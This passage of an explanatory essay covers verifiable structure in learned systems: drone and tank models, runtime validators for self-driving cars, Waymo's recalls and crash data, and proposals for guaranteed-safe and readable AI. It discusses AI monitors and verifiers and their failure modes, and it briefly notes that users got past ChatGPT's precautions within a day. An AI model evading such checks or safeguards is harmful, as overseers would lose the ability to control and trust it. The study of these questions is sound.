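Vehicles suit a more modest approach, since engineers know the laws of motion well but not every force. Near the ground, for example, air from a drone's rotors pushes back on it in a way that is hard to model. In *Neural Lander* (2019), Shi, Shi and colleagues kept the standard equations of motion, trained a network to predict this extra force, and limited how sharply the network's output could change. They proved that the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks to a margin proportional to the largest error in the predicted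 force.

A simplified version shows where the guarantee comes from. Let v be the drone's vertical speed, v* the target speed, u the acceleration that the controller commands, and d the unknown acceleration from the air. The network estimates d as d̂, and the controller uses

dv/dt = u + d
u = −2·(v − v*) − d̂

For a constant target, the speed error E = v − v* follows dE/dt = −2E + (d − d̂). If the network's estimate d̂ is never off from d by more than 0.2 m/s², the speed error settles to within 0.2/2 = 0.1 m/s of zero.

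The figure of 0.2 comes from flight tests, so it has the same weakness as a sampled residual. A hard limit on the network's output gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose the true acceleration from the air never exceeds 0.5 m/s² in either direction, and the designer likewise caps the network's output at 0.3 m/s². The network's error then cannot exceed 0.8 m/s², even if its weights are random, and the speed error settles to within 0.4 m/s.

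Without the network, the same controller would guarantee 0.25 m/s. Adding the network weakens the worst-case guarantee but should improve ordinary flights. Before training starts, an engineer can decide whether to accept this trade-off, which would be impossible if the network replaced the equations of motion.

### A proof about the wrong equation

The main objection to these proofs is that each concerns a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, the designers of the quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 competition replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle ReLU more easily than trigonometric functions. The 68 proofs of stability therefore apply to the imitation, and they establish nothing definite about a real quadrotor unless someone also bounds the difference between the imitation and the real quadrotor.

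Dovelos also says explicitly that the guarantee concerns the stated model. One of the five bugs swapped the electrical conductivities of blood and heart tissue, and the checker caught it because the specification had them correct. If the specification had contained the same mistake, the checker would have certified an impedance of about 137 ohms instead of 94.

Suppose a PINN solves dx/dt = −0.5x for the open tank with no residual and an exact starting value. Its certified error is zero, but evaporation makes the real tank cool at a rate of 0.8x. Water that starts 40 degrees above room temperature is therefore 18.0 degrees above it after an hour, not the predicted 24.3.

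Control engineers have a good reply, which is to include the model's error in the proof. If the real system departs from the equation by at most m, then m can simply be added to the residual:

E(t) ≤ (r + m)·(exp(L·t) − 1)/L

In the open tank, the missing cooling is 0.3x, or at most 12 degrees per hour. With L = −0.5, the error after one hour is at most 12 × 0.787, or 9.4 degrees. The certified range is therefore 14.9 to 33.7 degrees, which includes the true value. *Robust control* applies the same principle by choosing actions that remain safe for every error within the bound.

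The proof now depends on m, which can't be calculated from the network but is easier to measure when the equation is explicit. At 40 degrees above room temperature, the equation predicts cooling at 20 degrees per hour, while a thermometer in the open tank would show cooling at 32. An engineer can repeat this test over the whole operating range and keep running it after the system goes into service. An end-to-end network has no separate assumption that can be tested this way.

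Fitting the equation to the same data weakens the reply. If training has already raised k to 0.8, the model matches the thermometer readings and m appears to be zero until someone insulates the walls. Useful tests must therefore include the changes that operators intend to make, and the bound on m must allow for conditions between the ones tested. A proof about a structured model reduces what people have to establish by experiment but doesn't eliminate it.

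### Do aviation regulators give credit for structure?

Aviation regulators already require detailed evidence about software. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the behaviour of the finished model. The paper does not offer lighter requirements for a network with physical equations built in. It defers detailed guidance on "hybrid AI", which is EASA's term for combinations of machine learning with logic or encoded knowledge.

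Structure can still help an applicant indirectly by making the required evidence easier to produce. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, contributed a benchmark to the verification competition partly to show what such evidence might look like. Its networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties to prove come from engineering knowledge. For example, the estimate should move in a consistent direction when certain readings rise. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026.

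The networks in that benchmark are ordinary ones with no built-in equations. Knowledge of the part is written as a requirement on the finished model, and a verifier checks whether the model meets it. A regulator can accept a proof that it does without deciding whether the designer built the property in or the network learned it. An applicant with a hybrid model would likewise have to present the built-in guarantee as a stated property with a proof, and show separately that the equations describe the aircraft.

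## Structure inside the model or around it: self-driving cars

Waymo, Wayve and Tesla all build self-driving systems from large neural networks, but they disagree about how much structure engineers should build in. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs robotaxis in more than ten American cities, keeps some of its networks' intermediate results in a form that people can read. A separate component checks each planned path before the car follows it. Tesla and Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, prefer an end-to-end system, which learns to turn raw sensor data into driving commands with no fixed interface between its parts. Thousands of cars using these systems are now on public roads, so driving is the largest commercial test of whether built-in structure makes a learned system easier to control and verify.

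### What Waymo still fixes in advance

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company blog post from December 2025, describes a system with three main networks. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A third, the World Decoder, uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

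The networks exchange information in two forms. The first is *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training and which people cannot read directly. The second is a compact description of the scene, made up of objects, their attributes and a map of the lanes. Training adjusts everything together, from the final path back to the sensors, as in an end-to-end system. Waymo keeps the readable description so that other software can check the car's plans, simulate traffic and grade the driving.

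An engineer can check that description to see whether the car detected a cyclist on its left. But the World Decoder also receives the embeddings, so it can act on information that the description leaves out. If an engineer deleted the cyclist from Waymo's description, the car might still steer around the cyclist. The description is therefore better for checking a plan than for explaining it. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem with leakage, although their designers intended all the information to pass through the readable scores.

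Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes a further move away from hand-built structure. Early self-driving systems had separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and the post calls the result "modular spaghetti". Waymo now favours "fewer, larger models" that learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", a position close to Sutton's. The car treats even its detailed map as just one more input to weigh alongside its sensors.

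The main hard constraint left is the runtime validator. Waymo describes it as an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that would violate them or risk a collision. However, Waymo also says the layer is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how much of the layer consists of fixed rules.

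Its independence is also uncertain. According to the December post, the World Decoder produces both the proposed paths and signals for validating them. If it misses a pedestrian, the plan and the information used to check it could both be wrong in the same way. Testing raises the same concern. Waymo uses a learned Critic to find bad driving and a learned Simulator to test improvements. Without a good Critic, according to the August post, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the Simulator and the driving software all derive from one foundation model, so they may share its blind spots.

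### The case for one network

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues against fixed rules in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He objects mainly because a car encounters something new on every drive. On the day of the interview, a road worker was unrolling material by a pedestrian crossing but did not want to step out, and the car had to work out whether it could pass. Nobody can write a rule for every such scene or record them all in advance, he says, so the system has to generalise.

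Kendall's evidence is how quickly Wayve's software adapts. After training in Britain, it needed hundreds of hours of American data to come within 10% of its best performance, and it needed less data for each new market after that. Wayve showed journalists a Nissan driving in Tokyo four months after it first tested that vehicle or drove in that city. These results are impressive for a system that does not need a detailed map of each city, though Wayve measured them itself. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* notes that the company's cars in London had safety drivers.

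Some people in the industry want to add hard constraints to an end-to-end network. Kendall replies that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost and complexity. For example, a rule against crossing a solid line could leave a car stuck behind a double-parked van, while a network trained on human driving would go round it. Engineers could add exceptions to the rule, but they would then be writing the kind of code that the network was meant to replace.

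Kendall says it is naive to expect engineers to trace the actions of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. He proposes studying the machine with data instead, and asking it questions. Wayve's LINGO model can describe risks while it drives, and Kendall imagines regulators questioning such a system about its decisions. But its answers are also outputs of a network, so a plausible explanation for braking doesn't prove that the car braked for that reason.

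Kendall accepts that more data alone will not make a network safe. He wants an architecture that learns end to end, is "functionally safe", and can support "a robust behavioral safety case". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The word "behavioral" suggests that the evidence would come mainly from what the car does in tests, not from proofs about its parts. He mentions simulation, better measurement and a safety approval process before software goes on the road, but does not say what results would be good enough or which features of the architecture would make it functionally safe.

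Behavioural evidence is hard to gather for rare events. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse, a maker would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car with the human death rate would have a 5% chance, or exp(−3), of driving that far without one. After a major software update, the old miles may no longer count. Waymo has the same problem, but it can at least make a separate argument about its validator.

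Tesla took a similar route to Wayve. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, described a single network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as companies that say such systems can reason in a humanlike way. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. The article gives no figures for that comparison.

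Each company's position suits its business. Waymo has spent more than 15 years building sensors, maps and a record of driverless miles, and Axios points out that the standards it recommends would raise the requirements for newer rivals. Wayve wants to license one product to many carmakers, which would be much harder if every city needed a detailed map. Tesla has committed to cameras, so a rule requiring lidar would be expensive for it.

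Waymo and Wayve disagree less about the technology than their marketing suggests. Waymo trains its networks end to end, and Wayve agrees that safety has to shape the architecture. They differ mainly over whether a fixed check should be able to overrule the network.

### How a runtime validator works

Engineers were checking untrusted controllers long before robotaxis. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and co-workers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers run new control software on a machine without having to trust it. It pairs the complex controller with a simple backup that they have already verified, and a checker decides which one is in charge:

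1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The checker calculates where that action would leave the machine by the time of the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary truck, and the backup is to brake at 5 m/s². At speed v and braking rate b, a car needs

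stopping distance = v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

If the checker runs ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. When the truck is 50 metres away and the network proposes to hold its speed, the gap at the next check will be 48 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so the checker allows it. At 41 metres, the next gap would be only 39, so the backup applies the brakes immediately and the car stops with a metre to spare, even if the network's weights are random.

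Switching suddenly from normal driving to full braking is uncomfortable and can itself cause accidents. *Control barrier functions*, which Aaron Ames and co-workers developed in their current form in the 2010s, intervene more gradually. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For the car, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop, where d is the gap to the truck:

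h = d − v²/(2b)

The checker then requires every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. Starting from a positive value, it can never drop below h(0)·exp(−α·t), which is always above zero, so the car never reaches the limit.

To turn this into a limit on the pedals, let a be the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The gap shrinks at rate v, so

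dh/dt = −v·(1 + a/b)

and the requirement becomes

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

With α = 2 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap may hold its speed but not accelerate. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder at 45 metres, and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver, but this depends on a good choice of h. If the designer had used the gap d alone, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the variable a, so the formula would not determine how hard to brake.

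The general version works for any machine that follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where x is its state and u the action. The checker looks for the action closest to the network's proposal u_p:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

This is a projection like the ones that correct a network's outputs, except that the limit is recalculated as the machine moves. For a system of this form, the constraint is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second. If there are several constraints and no action satisfies them all, someone has to decide which one to relax. This happens, for instance, when braking for the truck would cause a collision from behind.

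### When the reported distance is wrong

The checker gets the gap to the truck from the perception system, which in a modern car is largely a neural network. Suppose perception reports 50 metres when the true gap is 35. The check passes, because 50 is more than 40, but the car can no longer stop in time. Even if it braked fully at that moment, it would hit the truck at 7.1 m/s. If perception keeps adding 15 metres, the backup won't start braking until the reported gap is 40 metres and the true gap is 25, and the car will hit the truck at 12.2 m/s, or 44 km/h.

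The formula is correct and the checker works as its designers intended. The unverified part of the system is now perception, and the proof holds only if perception supplies an accurate distance. Critics of hybrid models make the same complaint about equations whose inputs come from a network. The checker is still better than none, because a planning mistake can no longer cause this crash by itself.

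Engineers can add a margin for perception error, just as they can add model error to a certificate for a physical equation. If perception is never wrong by more than 15 metres, the car will stop in time if the backup brakes at a reported 55 metres. However, the backup will then brake 15 metres earlier than necessary whenever perception reports a truck's distance correctly. Engineers also need evidence for the 15-metre bound, which offline verification can't supply because nobody can write down the set of all possible street scenes. A margin also doesn't help if perception misses the truck altogether.

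A separate measurement is a better remedy, as it was for the cooling tank. Lidar measures distances directly, so a checker could compare the planned path with the raw laser readings without needing to know what the object is. That would make the gap to a truck much more trustworthy. Checks on physical limits can rely on such measurements, but most traffic laws depend on recognising what something is. Lidar distances would not reveal whether a school bus has its red lights on, whether a row of cones closes a lane, or what a police officer's raised hand means.

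Some dangers are also invisible to every sensor. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. A check that covers only detected objects would pass until the child appeared. A stricter check could assume that someone might step out from any hidden spot. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 5 metres only if it is going no faster than 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h, even with no delay before braking.

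### Rules the cars broke

U.S. traffic laws clearly require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in 2025. The company explains this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

The cars had often recognised the bus and begun to stop. But Waymo had also designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every car to prioritise staying stopped.

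The update did not end the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled this situation better than human drivers, but that Austin's school district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the change. A year later NHTSA began to review whether the remedy had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the update. Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

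One of the later incidents was instead caused by a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked the assistant, who was in Michigan, whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). As in the braking example, the car acted on a wrong input, but here a person supplied it. Human oversight made the outcome worse in this case, since the car had already stopped.

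Other recalls involve failures both to recognise hazards and to prioritise them correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains why its cars drove into closed sections of freeway. In April, six cars in Phoenix did so because they failed to recognise ramp-closure signs. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking a closed lane because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

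Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury, but California banned the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It also issued a second recall of the same fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Three months earlier, in its August post, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language models help the car understand.

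The recall reports on buses, floods and construction zones do not mention the validator. Waymo says the validator checks every path against traffic law, yet the cars followed illegal paths. The validator may have had no effective rule for these cases, it may have received a wrong description of the scene, or another priority may have outweighed the rule. An outsider can't tell which, and the distinction matters to anyone asked to rely on the validator as a backstop.

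The school-bus recall partly supports both sides of the argument about structure. Waymo's engineers could trace the behaviour to a named feature and reverse a priority within about two months of the first known event. With a single network, they would probably have had to add training examples and test whether the behaviour had changed. But the fault came from the sort of complexity Kendall warns about. A hand-designed priority depended on the prediction software in a way nobody had noticed until the predictions changed.

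End-to-end systems may also break clear rules. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency opened it in October 2026 with only four reports and has not decided whether to investigate. Kendall says that Wayve's safety and comfort scores are almost the same across countries, and that road signs and local driving rules take the most work. His account fits Waymo's recalls, where the cars mostly avoided collisions but misapplied rules about signs, signals and closed lanes.

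Waymo's quickest remedy was to restrict where its cars could go. On the day of the flood incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from high-speed roads that might flood. This works without anyone understanding the network, and any company can do it with any architecture, provided the car obeys the restriction.

### Crash figures

Despite these recalls, Waymo's safety record is very good. In figures from September 2026, covering 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% lower. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, with about 185 for Waymo's cars compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

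The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer events. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), an earlier update covering 220 million miles, a 94% reduction meant 47 fewer crashes. The cars had about three, where human drivers would have had about 50. With worse luck the cars could have had eight, which would still have been 84% fewer. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, says in the same post that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

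These figures leave out much of what went wrong in the recalls. Waymo bases its human benchmark on surface streets, so the comparison does not cover freeways, where its cars entered construction zones. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The crash figures also omit cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

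Tesla's published record is harder to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of Cybercab service, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the number of miles driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further deadly crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on, but the federal records are partly redacted. Those cars also had human drivers who were supposed to intervene, so the crashes reflect the combined performance of driver and software.

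The mix of roads also affects the crash rate. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic, notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports in about a year. City streets are more complicated than highways, so the crash rate could rise even if the software had not changed.

Even perfect data on both fleets would not show which architecture is safer, because the fleets also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, detailed maps, chosen operating areas and years of driverless testing, while Tesla relies on cameras. Lidar can be used without Waymo's architecture, since Wayve trains its end-to-end system for cars with and without it. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes on certain routes and Waymo's cars have 5. If the sensors, maps and networks alone would have cut crashes to 6, the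 validator prevented one. If they would have cut crashes only to 20, it prevented 15. The published reduction would be 95% in both cases.

Waymo could separate these effects by running the same software in its simulator with the validator on and off. It could also publish how often the validator rejects a plan on the road, and how many of those plans would probably have led to a crash. The simulator would have to reproduce the perception errors that occur in real traffic, because a validator that always receives the true distance to the truck will look better than it is.

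## What this means for general-purpose AI

The bioreactor model's designers knew that mass is conserved in every such tank and built that law in, which rules out a whole class of wrong forecasts, such as growth in a tank with no cells. A large language model, which continues text one word or word fragment at a time, has no comparable equation. It does have a hard constraint, because the last step of its calculation turns scores into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, whatever the weights. But this constraint doesn't rule out any sentence, so a model can satisfy it and still recommend a fatal dose of a medicine.

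Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing law. Some want to write down a model of the world and prove that the AI's actions are safe within it. Others want an AI, or a model of the world, that people can read like computer code. Engineers have built named concepts and sparse connections into language models. Users can also ask an AI for answers in a form that a simple program can check.

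### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing an AI with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit.

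For an AI that controls a water heater, the world model is an equation for the temperature, the specification is that the water never exceeds 60°C, and the verifier checks that no command the AI may send can break that limit. The AI can remain a black box. A car with a runtime validator divides the work in the same way, but here the checks extend to any effect that the world model covers.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot verify powerful systems, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release.

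The value of a proof depends on the world model it uses, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. By this ranking, a proof that relies on a learned simulator moves most of the opacity into the simulator.

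People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general-purpose AI. They suggest listing a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This works well for a warehouse robot, because if nobody nearby moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot can keep far enough away to stop in time, whichever way they walk. The method works badly for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, because some possible readers would misuse almost any answer. If the chatbot had to be safe with every possible reader, it could say very little.

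A world model can also include its own margin of error. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI stays safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the real system stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in ten thousand, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Using the formula requires an estimate of ε. An engineer can estimate it for the water heater with a thermometer, but nobody knows how to measure it for a model of how societies respond to new technology.

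### Writing down what counts as harm

Specifications are routine in some fields. Engineers already prove that a controller keeps a drone inside a safe region, or that a medical device's software has certain properties. Writing a specification gets harder as the AI's task becomes more open-ended.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the reader and the world that may be impossible to list. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but verifying that requires a reliable way to read the network's beliefs. The orbit experiments showed how hard that is, even for something as well defined as gravitational force. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

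One compromise is to write the specification in logic and use a neural network to interpret some of its terms. A rule might be "do not administer a treatment that harms the patient", with a network trained to classify what counts as harm. The proof would then hold whenever the network classifies harm correctly. This resembles the serial bioreactor, except that there an engineer can compare the learned growth rate with measurements from the tank.

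### What the critics dispute

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the framework's co-authors, singles out two critiques as the most substantial. One is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that a proof relative to a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

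In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the other critic, Andrew Dickson, compares the framework with the methods structural engineers use to estimate what a bridge can bear. He doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI, partly because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A reader replied under the piece that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws of everyday matter.

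The reply is correct about the laws, but it doesn't help much with the questions that matter for safety. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, even a perfect physical model cannot predict whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, and those facts have to come from observation.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer where someone can test the assumptions. In the open tank, for example, a thermometer could show how far off the equation was. For a chatbot, writing down "this advice will not harm the reader" makes the assumption explicit but doesn't give anyone a way to test it.

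They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a network could contain an accurate model that people cannot audit, so the argument supports level 1 on their scale better than level 3.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a mathematical result that is narrow in scope, though it seems to rule out the whole project. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. It shows that no system can be all three. The proofs are related to Alan Turing's halting problem, and a similar puzzle illustrates the idea. Suppose a program queries the AI about whether the program itself will ever stop.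 If the AI answers "it runs forever", the program stops. Otherwise it keeps running. Either definite answer would be false, so a safe AI must decline to give one. A person who trusts the AI can work out in a minute that the program then runs forever, so the AI falls short of human ability.

The AI therefore fails at a task that a human can do. An overseer can tolerate this failure because the system gives no answer rather than a false one. The paper notes that real deployments can use more practical definitions of safety and trust.

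### ARIA turns to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI since 2024 to turn these ideas into working tools. At first the programme focused on controlling physical systems with mathematical guarantees, but ARIA changed its direction in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved so quickly that the agency saw little point in paying a team to train specialised ones. ARIA stopped a funding competition close to its deadline and broadened the programme's tools to cover other areas, including software and hardware verification.

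Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. In the updated programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building tools. She makes cybersecurity the first application and allows for physical systems later.

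ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI, not to any failure of world models. Dalrymple adds that results come back faster in information technology. Still, the new target avoids much of what critics object to. For a firewall, the world model is mostly a description of how a program runs on a processor, and people designed both. HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent by putting formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

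Verification used to take too much human effort for most projects, and AI may now do most of that work. Ammann expects people to shift their attention to auditing the specification and the assumptions around it, because an overseer has to trust these when machines write both the code and the proof. She wants tools that search for hidden assumptions and surprising cases, and monitors that check during operation whether the world still fits the model. A buyer also needs evidence that a proof applies to the version of the software running on the buyer's machine.

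### Writing the AI in readable code

The guaranteed-safe approach leaves the AI opaque and describes its surroundings. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes replacing the opaque AI with code. A language model writes an ordinary program and improves it through pull requests, which are proposed edits that reviewers can accept or reject. The powerful model stays confined in a laboratory, and only the audited program leaves. If a program that scores job applications marks women down, a reviewer can find the rule responsible and delete it.

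Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Over the versions they examined, it gained more than 700 Elo points of playing strength while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Its developers then added a neural network, as Sutton would have predicted.

Segerie and Gédéon also tried the idea on photographs of flowers. They trained one network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disk at a flower's centre. A third, with 25 parameters, combined the two outputs to detect flower heads with 85% accuracy. They added detectors for leaves and stems to make a complete flower recogniser. None of the networks had more than 1,000 parameters.

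The complete readable system was right 76% of the time on a test set in which half the pictures showed the flower. A single network of about the same size as one of the detectors, trained in the usual way, reached 92%, so the readable system made three times as many errors. Segerie and Gédéon also had to sort the training segments by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

The structure did provide one kind of control. When researchers replaced the petal detector with another, trained from a different starting point on slightly different data, accuracy hardly changed, because the rest of the system had not come to depend on the old detector's quirks. An engineer could therefore repair one part without retraining the others. This was impossible in the river model, where the tanks had lost their roles during training.

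Scaling up is the harder problem. Segerie and Gédéon suggest that 10 million concepts at 10 lines each would make 100 million lines of code, about the figure they give for macOS. A reviewer reading 1,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 400 years. Segerie and Gédéon plan to have AI systems do much of the reviewing, so the overseer's confidence would depend on those systems as well as on the code.

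### Does compression favour readable models?

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants a readable world model that does not act or pursue goals. People would consult it, for example to learn how to align more powerful systems. He thinks the model can be readable because people already understand the world in layers. A biologist explains a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind.

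His central argument is that compressing a large body of data as far as possible should produce a description people can follow, if programmers measure length in a readable language such as Python. The shortest complete description would state whatever many details have in common only once, at a higher level. A neural network would be a long way to write it, because every weight adds to the length.

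Small cases support his view. Interpretability researchers analyzed a network trained to add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2, and found that it used sines and cosines to do what one short line of Python can do.

But the argument doesn't exclude opaque parts. Suppose a readable program predicts a set of records and leaves 5 bits of unexplained detail in each. Including a network adds a million bits for the weights and reduces the unexplained detail to 4 bits per record. The program alone is the shorter description for fewer than a million records, but for more than a million, the shortest description is the program plus the network, which is a grey-box model.

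Ruthenis would reply that if the network has found a real pattern, there must be an even shorter, readable rule for it. That is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some subjects but not others. Newton's law of gravitation replaces an enormous number of separate facts about orbits, but it is much less clear that a short rule could replace what a person knows about faces, or about which of a city's streets flood.

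He also notes that any general programming language can be translated into any other with a fixed overhead. This is true, but it doesn't make the result readable. A few hundred lines of Python can run a neural network, so those lines together with the weights are already a translation of the network into Python, yet the weights are no easier to understand.

Even where a short description exists, it may be hard to follow, just as programmers struggle to read code that others have made as short as possible. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. He compares the remaining work to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He has not yet built the compressor, and he says he has only preliminary ideas for one of its three main parts, finding which pieces of raw data belong together.

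### Readable code, unreadable contents

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, objects that designers who want readable code already have most of it. In November 2024 he discussed this online with a researcher who hoped to design the algorithms of intelligence by hand instead of having training produce them. Byrnes divided a learning system into the code that learns, the code that uses what it has learned, and the store of learned content. In a language model, people wrote the first two and understand how they work, so only the third, the weights, is opaque.

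A different format for the learned content would not help much by itself. Suppose the system stored its knowledge as a network of causes and effects instead of weights. After training on the real world, the network might contain billions of entries such as "item 92,852,384 makes item 8,593,483 more likely". Each entry would have a clear logical form, but nobody would know what the items referred to.

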